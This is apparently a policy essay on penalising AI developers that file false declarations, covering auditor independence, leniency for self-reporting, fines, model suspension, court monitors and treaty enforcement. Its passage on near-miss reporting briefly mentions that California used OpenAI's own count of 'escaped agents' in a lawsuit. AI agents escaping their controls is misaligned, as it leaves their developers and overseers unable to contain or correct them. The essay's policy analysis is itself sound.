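Under both the Illinois act and the federal FRONTIER bill, a large developer chooses its own annual auditor. The federal bill forbids the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and bans any payment that depends on the result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired would still have a reason to report favourably. The bill also gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary records, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying.

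The four researchers who ran the inspection experiment in Gujarat also worked with the state's regulator on a study of pollution audits, published in 2013. Highly polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own readings put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement would be very unlikely to produce.

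The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some of the same auditors worked for plants in both groups and were more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most.

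The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The table shows which of these changes the American proposals would adopt.

| | Gujarat reform | FRONTIER annual audit | FRONTIER verifier, for very large developers | ARI's blueprint, final phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The regulator, at random | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer chooses one verifier, the government another |
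| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The developer | The developer | The developer, through a fund the regulator runs |
| Who repeats the work | Separate teams, for a random sample | Nobody | Another assessment, if the Under Secretary orders one | The second verifier, and government examiners for a share of cases |

The verifiers would be harder to capture than the annual auditors. They would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft that officials had never seen. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it approved proved to be inadequately controlled. But the bill makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they were negligent. ARI would allow such immunity only while the government was examining the same risks itself. It would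 also limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer and require verifiers to rotate.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that licensing does not cure the conflict of interest. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer would risk its own money on its judgement of the developer. The insurer would then have a strong reason to check for dangers that lead to claims, but less reason to check for a false compute total, because that injures nobody the insurer would have to pay.

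Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and a body to audit the auditors. The Gujarat results support all three, but paying for accuracy requires a result that someone can check. A technician can repeat a chimney reading, and an auditor can recount the operations in a training log. Tests of dangerous abilities have no agreed answer to check against, so a regulator could not pay auditors for accuracy on those tests.

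### How penalties can silence companies

All this assumes that companies will keep producing records and reports for others to check. A heavy penalty for false statements may lead them to say less. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures and found that they gave investors less information afterwards rather than better information. Reducing liability can have the opposite effect. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied 523 technology companies and found that more of them published forecasts after Congress protected honest forecasts from some shareholder lawsuits in 1995, and that the forecasts were no less accurate.

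In her 1994 article "The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability", the law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out that higher fines can discourage a company from investigating its own staff. Investigations deter some employees from breaking the law, but they also create evidence that makes the government more likely to discover the offences that still occur, for which the company is then fined. If the second effect is larger, the company saves money by not investigating, and a higher fine increases that saving.

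An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each year there is a 20 percent chance that someone at a developer makes a false declaration without the company's leaders knowing, and a 10 percent chance that the authorities then find out. The fine is $100 million, so the expected penalty is $2 million. If the company set up an internal unit to check every declaration, staff would be more careful and the chance of a false declaration would fall to 10 percent. But the unit would catch the remaining cases and write them up, and its files would raise the chance of discovery to 40 percent. If the company kept quiet about what the unit found, its expected penalty would double to $4 million, even though false declarations would be half as likely. With a $1 billion fine, the unit would raise the expected penalty by $20 million.

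### When self-reporting pays

As a remedy, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1997 that the basic fine stay high but be reduced sharply for a company that monitors its staff, reports what it finds and cooperates. The same example shows that the size of the reduction matters. The table leaves out the cost of running the unit.

| Rule | No unit | Unit, and the company stays silent | Unit, and the company reports |
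|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million in every case | $2 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| $30 million if the company reports | $2 million | $4 million | $3 million |
| $10 million if the company reports | $2 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| $300 million for knowing silence, otherwise $100 million | $2 million | $12 million | $10 million |
| $300 million for knowing silence, $10 million if the company reports | $2 million | $12 million | $1 million |

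Without a discount, a company that already has the unit would hide what it finds, because reporting turns a 40 percent chance of the fine into a certainty. A 70 percent discount is enough to make it report but too small to make the unit worth having. Only a discount of more than 80 percent does both. Punishing silence more heavily than error makes a company report what it knows, but in the fourth row its cheapest option is still not to look. Legislators who dislike large discounts would have to require the internal checks.

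The example concerns errors that earn the company nothing. If reporting also meant withdrawing a model, the lost profit would be a reason not to report. Under the last rule in the table, a company that had found a false declaration would report it only if doing so cost less than $110 million in lost business. Leniency on this scale would lead companies to report mistakes and the misconduct of individual managers, but not the $2 billion lie.

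The daily penalties in the FRONTIER bill discourage developers from confessing to errors they find late. Suppose a court would count every day a false transparency report stayed online and impose the maximum of $1 million a day, and that a developer that stays silent has a 10 percent chance of being discovered after a year. Its expected penalty is then $36.5 million. A developer that found the error on day 20 would save money by reporting it, which would cost $20 million. One that found it on day 60 would save money by hiding it, because reporting would cost $60 million. Congress could solve this by starting the count on the day the company learned of the error, so that the penalty fell on developers that stayed silent rather than on honest ones.

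US environmental law already offers leniency to companies that report their own violations. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of the penalty if it discovers a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and it excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that factories were more likely to use the policy if regulators had recently inspected them, which suggests that leniency works best on companies that think they may be caught anyway.

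Cartel enforcers let only the first company to confess escape prosecution, so each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that files a false declaration alone has no accomplice company to fear. Legal rewards for employees who report the falsehood could create the same pressure. If 20 people knew the true compute total, any of them could end the company's chance of leniency by reporting before it did.

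California, New York and Illinois do not reduce penalties for prompt correction, although a court in California could treat it as evidence that a violation was less severe. ARI would protect a developer that finds and corrects its own filing errors in good faith. A dishonest developer could abuse that protection by launching a model on a deliberately false declaration and confessing once it had secured the advantage. A sensible scheme would therefore exclude lies that senior managers approved, cover only corrections made before an investigation begins, and make the company give up what it gained from the false declaration.

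Honest reports of near misses need stronger protection than corrections do, because nobody could find most near misses otherwise. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme within ten days can avoid a penalty for it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes near misses among the incidents AI developers should report, and suggests that only developers that contribute information should receive what their competitors contribute. A safe harbour could bar the regulator from using a report to seek a penalty, but let it act on evidence from elsewhere. Now that California has used OpenAI's own count of escaped agents in its lawsuit, few developers will volunteer such numbers without a safe harbour.

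### Giving up the gain

Legislators can punish lies that leniency does not address with sanctions that grow with what the company had at stake. Disgorgement does this by definition, and it harms bystanders very little because the company loses only money it should not have made. Governments use it readily. The SEC obtained orders for $6.1 billion of disgorgement and interest in the year to September 2024, most of it from one failed cryptocurrency company. Deterring a company that might escape detection still requires an additional penalty.

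Disgorgement would be awkward to apply to an AI developer. In 2020 the Supreme Court limited the amount the SEC can recover this way to a wrongdoer's net profits, and a court might follow that approach in a case about a false declaration. A developer that spends more on computing than it earns could argue that it made no net profit. Yet a two-month lead over competitors, gained through the false declaration, might be worth billions without ever appearing in the developer's accounts.

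The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies delete technology instead of paying money. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. An order to delete a frontier model would be severe enough to match the stakes of almost any lie. But it would also take the model away from every business that had built on it. The link between the penalty and the offence would be weaker than in Everalbum's case, because a false declaration about a training run does not make the training itself unlawful. No government has ordered a leading developer to delete a frontier model, and a government that regarded the model as a national asset almost certainly would not.

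Turnover-based fines are easier to impose, and shareholders bear most of the cost. The European Commission is willing to fine large technology companies, and has fined Google several billion euros more than once. But the leading frontier developers are American. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation, which could have led to tariffs on European exporters with no connection to the case. A fine on an American developer during a race with China would probably provoke a similar threat.

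### Stopping a model or a company

The United States nearly shut down a large technology company for lying to a regulator. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephones and network equipment, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally sent American technology to Iran. It told the Commerce Department that it had disciplined the employees responsible, but it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. In April 2018 the department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped.

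President Trump then intervened, writing that too many jobs in China had been lost. In June the department agreed to replace the ban with a $1 billion penalty, another $400 million held in reserve, a new board, and a compliance team that the department would choose and ZTE would pay for ten years. The ban was severe enough as a threat but too severe to carry out, even against a foreign company. It also threatened ZTE's suppliers and customers, including mobile networks in several countries, which had done nothing wrong. The replacement was still much harsher than anything in the AI laws.

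The closest test of a sanction other than a fine on an AI developer came in June 2026, although nobody had accused the developer, Anthropic, of a false declaration. The Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. The episode shows that an American government will stop a leading developer's models, at least for a few weeks, and that customers and Congress will object quickly.

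Section 8 of the FRONTIER bill would give the Secretary of Commerce statutory power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on fresh evidence. The developer could obtain a hearing, but a court could not normally review an order until it became final. Disobeying an order would carry the bill's heaviest penalties, which are $10 million a day and, for wilful disobedience, prison.

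Lying is not a ground for such an order. If a developer hid a dangerous test result and then fixed the danger, the Secretary would still have to lift the suspension. The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to stop a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

Under the registration clause, the Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against a large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. In the invented case, if the developer was large enough to need a statement but had not registered because of its false compute total, it would be operating unlawfully, and a judge could order it to stop. It could resume once it filed the form, so it might lose only days, compared with the two months it had gained.

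Congress could add suspension as a penalty for proven, deliberate falsehoods. To limit the harm to bystanders, a court could let customers keep using existing models but forbid new releases or large training runs for a fixed period. Section 8 already allows a similarly partial measure, since it lets the Secretary restrict particular uses of a model. A government would find a three-month freeze on new releases easier to defend than a shutdown, though it would face pressure to lift the freeze early if a foreign competitor was close behind.

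### Public contracts and court monitors

Federal agencies can exclude a company from new contracts for making false statements, usually for no more than three years. Exclusion is meant to protect the government from an unreliable supplier, and an agency head can make an exception for a compelling reason. Exclusion also harms bystanders, since agencies lose a product and taxpayers pay more if the next supplier is more expensive.

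Governments have suspended strategic companies from public contracts when they had another supplier. In 2003 the US Air Force barred three Boeing units from new contracts because Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents during a competition for satellite launches. It moved seven launches to Lockheed Martin and kept the suspension in place for 20 months, although the two companies were its only suppliers of large rockets. The Pentagon has more choice in AI. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that it announced agreements that month with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to use their systems on classified networks. It could probably manage without any one of the eight. But for a developer with tens of billions of dollars in commercial revenue, losing public contracts might hurt less than a two-month delay.

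Among sanctions other than fines, a court-appointed monitor harms bystanders least. The company pays an outsider to watch it for several years and report to the judge or prosecutor, while its products stay on sale. For an AI developer, the monitor could check the training logs before each declaration, which would also raise the chance of catching another lie. Rich companies resist monitors, as Apple did after a federal judge appointed one in 2013. The judge had found that Apple conspired to raise the price of electronic books. Apple objected to the monitor's rate of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview its executives. An appeal court kept him in place, and he served two years.

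Prosecutors can also lose interest in independent monitoring. Boeing's proposed guilty plea of 2024 would have brought in an independent monitor, but the agreement that replaced it in 2025 let the company hire a compliance consultant instead. An AI law could prevent this by requiring a monitor after any deliberate false declaration. The regulator would choose the monitor, who would be paid from a common fund, as in Gujarat.

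## Punishing companies under an international AI agreement

In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set AI standards and verify compliance, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The leaders of the United States and China were not among them. If such a body received a false compute figure, it could not normally fine the company that produced it, because a treaty binds the states that join it. A company has no obligations under the treaty until its government turns it into national law, and only national regulators and courts can then penalise the company.

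International organisations can punish companies directly when the companies want something from them. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, can fine its contractors under the law of the sea convention. The World Bank bars firms that lie in their bids from the projects it finances. Both powers depend on the company having agreed to the organisation's terms to get a licence or contract.

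### From the company to the international body

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how companies' declarations normally reach an international body. British organisations file theirs in a secure database run by the UK's National Authority, which sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025*. In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority and the Commerce Department's regulations bind industry, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

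The most detailed proposal for AI has a similar chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Before any run above 10^22 operations began, even one by a private company, the government would have to report it to a Coalition Technical Body.

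Both figures in the invented case would be far above that ban's limit, so suppose the developer plans a run a hundred times smaller. It expects to use 1.3 × 10^24 operations but declares 0.9 × 10^24 to its government. The false figure makes a prohibited run look like one that inspectors may approve.

| Step | How the lie could enter | Who could punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to the company's filing officer | A manager leaves out the second training stage | The employer, or national prosecutors |
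| Company to national authority | The company files 0.9 knowing that the total is 1.3 | National regulators and prosecutors |
| National authority to international body | Officials pass on a figure they know or suspect is false, or change a true one | Other member states, acting against the state |
| Data centre operator to international inspectors | The operator shows them incomplete logs | National prosecutors, if national law covers lies to inspectors |

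A government can pass on a falsehood without knowing it. In 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that scientists at a state laboratory had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier without declaring it. The government said it had not known about the experiments, which came to light as it prepared its first declaration under a new agreement with the agency that required more detail. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in breach or refer it to the Security Council.

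### What the chemical and nuclear treaties require

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and this includes "enacting penal legislation with respect to such activity" (text from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Members must also extend those laws to their own citizens abroad. In a paper on this duty, the OPCW explained that the forbidden activities are "first and foremost - but not exclusively" those in Article I, such as making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. It also accepted that penal legislation can mean administrative sanctions instead of criminal ones. A member could therefore argue that it had met this duty by setting a long prison sentence for making nerve gas and a small fine, or none, for a false declaration.

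In the United States, a person who makes a chemical weapon can go to prison for life. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 also penalises anyone who wilfully fails to submit information required for declarations. The maximum civil penalty was originally $5,000 per violation and has risen with inflation to about $9,600. For refusing an inspection, the maximum is about $48,000, and each day of refusal counts as a separate violation. Knowingly committing either violation is also a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison. The State and Commerce Departments both enforce the civil penalties, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

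The act's clause on declarations covers missing information but does not separately mention false information, so prosecutors would charge a lie under section 1001, the general false-statement offence. A manager therefore risks five years in prison for filing a false declaration but only one for filing none. The lighter penalty for not filing works tolerably well for a known chemical plant, because officials notice when its declaration does not arrive, but it would work badly for a training run that officials had never heard of. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 itself makes it an offence to knowingly give a false answer to an official demand for information, punishable by up to two years in prison.

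Nuclear inspectors rely on companies' information too. The Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA, requires the state to declare such things as uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and research that uses no nuclear material. The IAEA's model text does not require states to penalise companies that supply false details, so each state decides for itself. The American implementing act, which Congress passed in 2006, resembles the chemical one. It allows a civil penalty of up to $25,000 (now about $39,000) for wilfully failing to report, as well as criminal charges.

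No government seems to have publicised a penalty against a company for a false declaration under either treaty. The known prosecutions concern the handling of chemicals rather than declarations about them. In the best-known American case, *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a romantic rival's door handle and letterbox. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of shipping chemicals to Syria without the required licences and gave two managers suspended prison sentences, but it was enforcing export rules.

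The lack of penalties could mean that companies report honestly, that officials let them correct errors quietly, or that false declarations go undetected. The first explanation is plausible for most of the chemical industry. A company that honestly declares a lawful plant faces paperwork and an occasional inspection but can keep selling its products. An AI developer that honestly declared a run of 1.3 × 10^24 operations under the draft treaty would have to cancel it. Honest reporting by chemical companies is therefore weak evidence that small penalties would be enough for AI developers.

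Many states have also been slow to pass the laws they promised. The OPCW (2025) counted 193 members, of which 130 had laws covering all of the initial measures it looks for, 36 had laws covering some, and 27 had passed none or had not reported any. Four years earlier, the OPCW (2021) had counted 118 with complete laws. The convention has been in force since 1997, and at three states a year, the remaining 63 would need another 21 years. Most of these states have little chemical industry, so the gap may do little harm at present. A similar gap could matter more for AI, because a company can build a data centre in a country with no existing AI industry.

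States also miss deadlines for their own declarations. The OPCW (2026) reported that 24 states had to declare planned work with the most dangerous chemicals, and that three of them filed after the October 2025 deadline.

### What the draft AI treaties say

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would also ban systems that need more than 10^24 operations. Governments would "self-report the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware", take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, and accept responsibility for regulating their own developers. The draft has no clause on penalties, so a government that only sent its developers a written warning could claim to have complied.

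Article IX of Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would require each state to "impose penalties to deter domestic researchers and organizations from conducting restricted research" and to change its laws where necessary. The wording differs between versions. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, penalties "shall be proportionate to the severity of the violation", which a lawyer would read as an obligation, but only "should be designed to act as a sufficient deterrent", which a lawyer would read as advice.

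The clause covers restricted research, which means work on better training methods and AI chips, but not false compute figures. The drafters plainly expected false declarations, because Article X protects whistleblowers who expose the "falsification of declarations", and Article VII lets inspectors rerun a declared computation to check whether it produces the declared result. But they did not require any state to punish the person responsible. A government could base a penalty on the separate duty not to permit oversized training runs, though the draft leaves the choice of sanction open. Adding "or from giving false information for a declaration" to Article IX would require states to punish false declarations.

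Scher and colleagues mention individual liability under international law only in a footnote, where they suggest that governments might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover deliberate attempts by researchers to build superintelligence. The footnote does not address false declarations. The International Criminal Court tries crimes against humanity, but neither the United States nor China has joined it.

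Agreements that governments have signed require less. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights lets each state decide how far the convention's duties apply to private companies and exempts national security, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. In November 2026, several governments and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed a French-led declaration on sharing information about serious incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the declaration is voluntary. Unusually, the companies endorsed it themselves, so a later version could include penalties that they accept by contract, as seabed miners do.

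The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to plan in September 2026 will also depend on companies reporting to their own governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Until the United States has a federal system, it can pass on only what companies volunteer or officials discover.

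### When a government protects the company

A government may not want to punish its most valuable AI developer, and some governments will own part of theirs. Global News reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer that endorsed the French-led declaration. A large fine on Cohere would then reduce the value of the government's stake.

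The OECD's 1997 convention against foreign bribery requires members to make bribing foreign officials a crime and forbids them to let national economic interest influence a prosecution. In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped its investigation of arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, the country's largest defence company, after Saudi officials threatened to stop sharing intelligence about terrorism. The government cited national security, which the convention does not list among the forbidden reasons, and Britain's highest court ruled the decision lawful. A government could make the same argument with more conviction to avoid prosecuting its leading AI developer.

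The United States then prosecuted BAE, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to a conspiracy that included making false statements to the American government about its anti-corruption programme, and paid a $400 million fine. American prosecutors could act because BAE had made those statements to American officials and did a great deal of business there. An AI treaty could create similar opportunities by having developers send the same declaration to every country where they sell their models. A lie would then be an offence in several countries, and a friendly government in one could not stop the others from prosecuting.

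National penalties are little use when the government takes part in the lie, because the prosecutor works for that government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states will be involved in the major AI projects, and it treats well-resourced states as the main threat to an agreement. The other members therefore need their own evidence. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they could use satellites and intelligence agencies, and they would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

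The draft is weaker on inspections and findings of violation. A surprise inspection, called a challenge inspection, would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own companies, and apparently also a finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspections on that convention, and they would do well to copy its voting rule too. Even so, no OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

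### Choosing the mildest jurisdiction

National AI laws already differ widely. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a study by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, which found that safeguards in the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia differ in scope, legal force and enforcement.

Suppose that one member of a treaty fines false declarations at 3 percent of revenue and another at $1 million. With the $40 billion in revenue and the 10 percent chance of detection assumed earlier, a company that plans to lie cuts its expected penalty from $120 million to $100,000 by filing in the second country. An honest company saves almost nothing, because it does not expect to be fined in either country. The country with the lower fine would therefore be most attractive to the companies that treaty members most need to watch.

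Moving a large data centre to save $120 million would be foolish, since it costs billions to build, but a developer could cheaply move the paperwork. A subsidiary in the country with milder penalties could rent the chips and file the declaration while the developer's engineers stayed where they were. Scher and colleagues foresaw a version of this for restricted research, in which a company in one country hires an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. Their draft holds all three states responsible. It does not spell out the same rule for declarations, and the simplest solution would be to let both the country where the chips are and the parent company's home country penalise a false declaration.

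Europe has had this problem with data protection. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads cases against them. It proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million over its privacy notices. Other national regulators objected, their joint board made Ireland reconsider, and the fine in 2021 was €225 million. The board could do this because EU law gives it binding authority over its members. Countries negotiating an AI treaty would be reluctant to give foreigners that power over their own companies.

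### Evidence that never reaches a prosecutor

International inspectors may find proof that a developer lied but be unable to give it to prosecutors. Governments admit inspectors to sensitive sites only because they promise to keep what they see confidential. Under the Scher draft, inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training facility, and after a challenge inspection they may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. The technical body would share everything it receives with the American and Chinese governments, but a prosecutor in a third country would have no right to it.

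These limits are sensible because a company would resist inspections much harder if inspectors could take away its training code. But in the scaled-down case, the prosecutor needs the logs that the inspectors had to leave behind. Military projects are even harder to prosecute. A defendant in a criminal trial is normally entitled to see the evidence, and a government may drop the case rather than reveal how its intelligence agency learned the true figure. American judges can let prosecutors substitute a summary for a secret document, provided the defendant can still mount a fair defence.

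A better method is to treat the inspectors' finding as a lead. If inspectors reran a declared workload and it did not match, they would tell the national authority, which would then obtain the logs under its own powers. The treaty would have to require companies to preserve those logs, and states to make destroying them an offence. States could also set a civil penalty for the mismatch itself, so that a regulator would have to prove only that the rerun and the declaration disagreed. It would not need to disclose the company's secrets or prove its state of mind. None of this would work if the national authority were unwilling to investigate.

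### Minimum penalties, extradition and sanctions on states

Negotiators could write into the treaty a minimum for each state's maximum corporate fine. The European Union's 2024 directive on environmental crime requires members to set their maximum fine for the most serious offences at 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million, or higher. The same rule in an AI treaty would end the contrast between a 3 percent fine and a $1 million one. It would not make any state impose the fine. The EU's court can penalise a member that fails to pass a required law, but no world court could penalise a state that passed the law and left it unused.

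Powerful states may also win exemptions. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large companies. If one country taxes a company less than that, another can collect the shortfall. In January 2026, after American pressure, the participating governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules. An AI treaty could similarly let a country where a developer sells its models collect the difference between a lenient fine and the treaty minimum, but the United States would probably object to that too.

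A duty to prosecute or extradite applies to individuals. Several treaties, including the UN convention against torture, require a state to try a suspect found on its territory or send them to a country that will. Belgium used that convention to pursue Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, who was living in Senegal. It asked for his extradition in 2005, the International Court of Justice ruled in its favour in 2012, and a special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016. The United States and China have refused to accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes under the torture convention, so Belgium could not have brought the same case against either.

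Ordinary extradition law is the first obstacle to extraditing AI executives. Many American treaties cover only crimes punishable by more than a year in prison in both countries, which would exclude failing to file a chemical declaration, an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. An AI treaty would therefore need to set a minimum prison term as well as a minimum fine. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and China does not extradite its own citizens, so a duty to extradite would matter mainly when an executive travelled.

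Arresting a foreign executive can put a country's own citizens at risk. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Days later, China detained two Canadians. It released them in September 2021, as Meng flew home under an agreement in which she accepted that she had made untrue statements and American prosecutors deferred the charges. If Canada had arrested her under a treaty that China had signed, the arrest would have been harder to call political, but China might still have detained the two Canadians.

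The last remedy is to punish the state. In 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's right to vote, partly because it had not declared the facilities behind a series of chemical attacks. The Executive Council proposed by Scher and colleagues could go much further by demanding extra monitoring, ordering a state to give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. If diplomacy and economic pressure failed, a single government with credible evidence could sabotage or even bomb another state's AI facilities. Such attacks are meant to stop a state racing towards superintelligence, and would be an absurd response to an understated compute total.

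Heavy sanctions can discourage states from reporting violations, just as heavy fines can discourage companies from reporting what they find when they investigate their own staff. Under the draft, a government that discovers an illegal training run must report it. If it would probably lose its chips as a result, it has a strong reason to conceal a run by its leading developer, and it would then be lying as well as the company. A workable treaty would treat a government that was deceived, reported the lie and prosecuted the liars far more leniently than one that had helped them. South Korea's mild treatment in 2004 was consistent with that approach.

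The draft treaty contains one way to punish a company without prosecuting it. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every monitored training run, so either side could make a developer caught lying wait a long time for its next approval. Each government could also use this power to delay the other's best company without good reason, so the treaty would need to limit refusals to stated grounds and let a third party review them.
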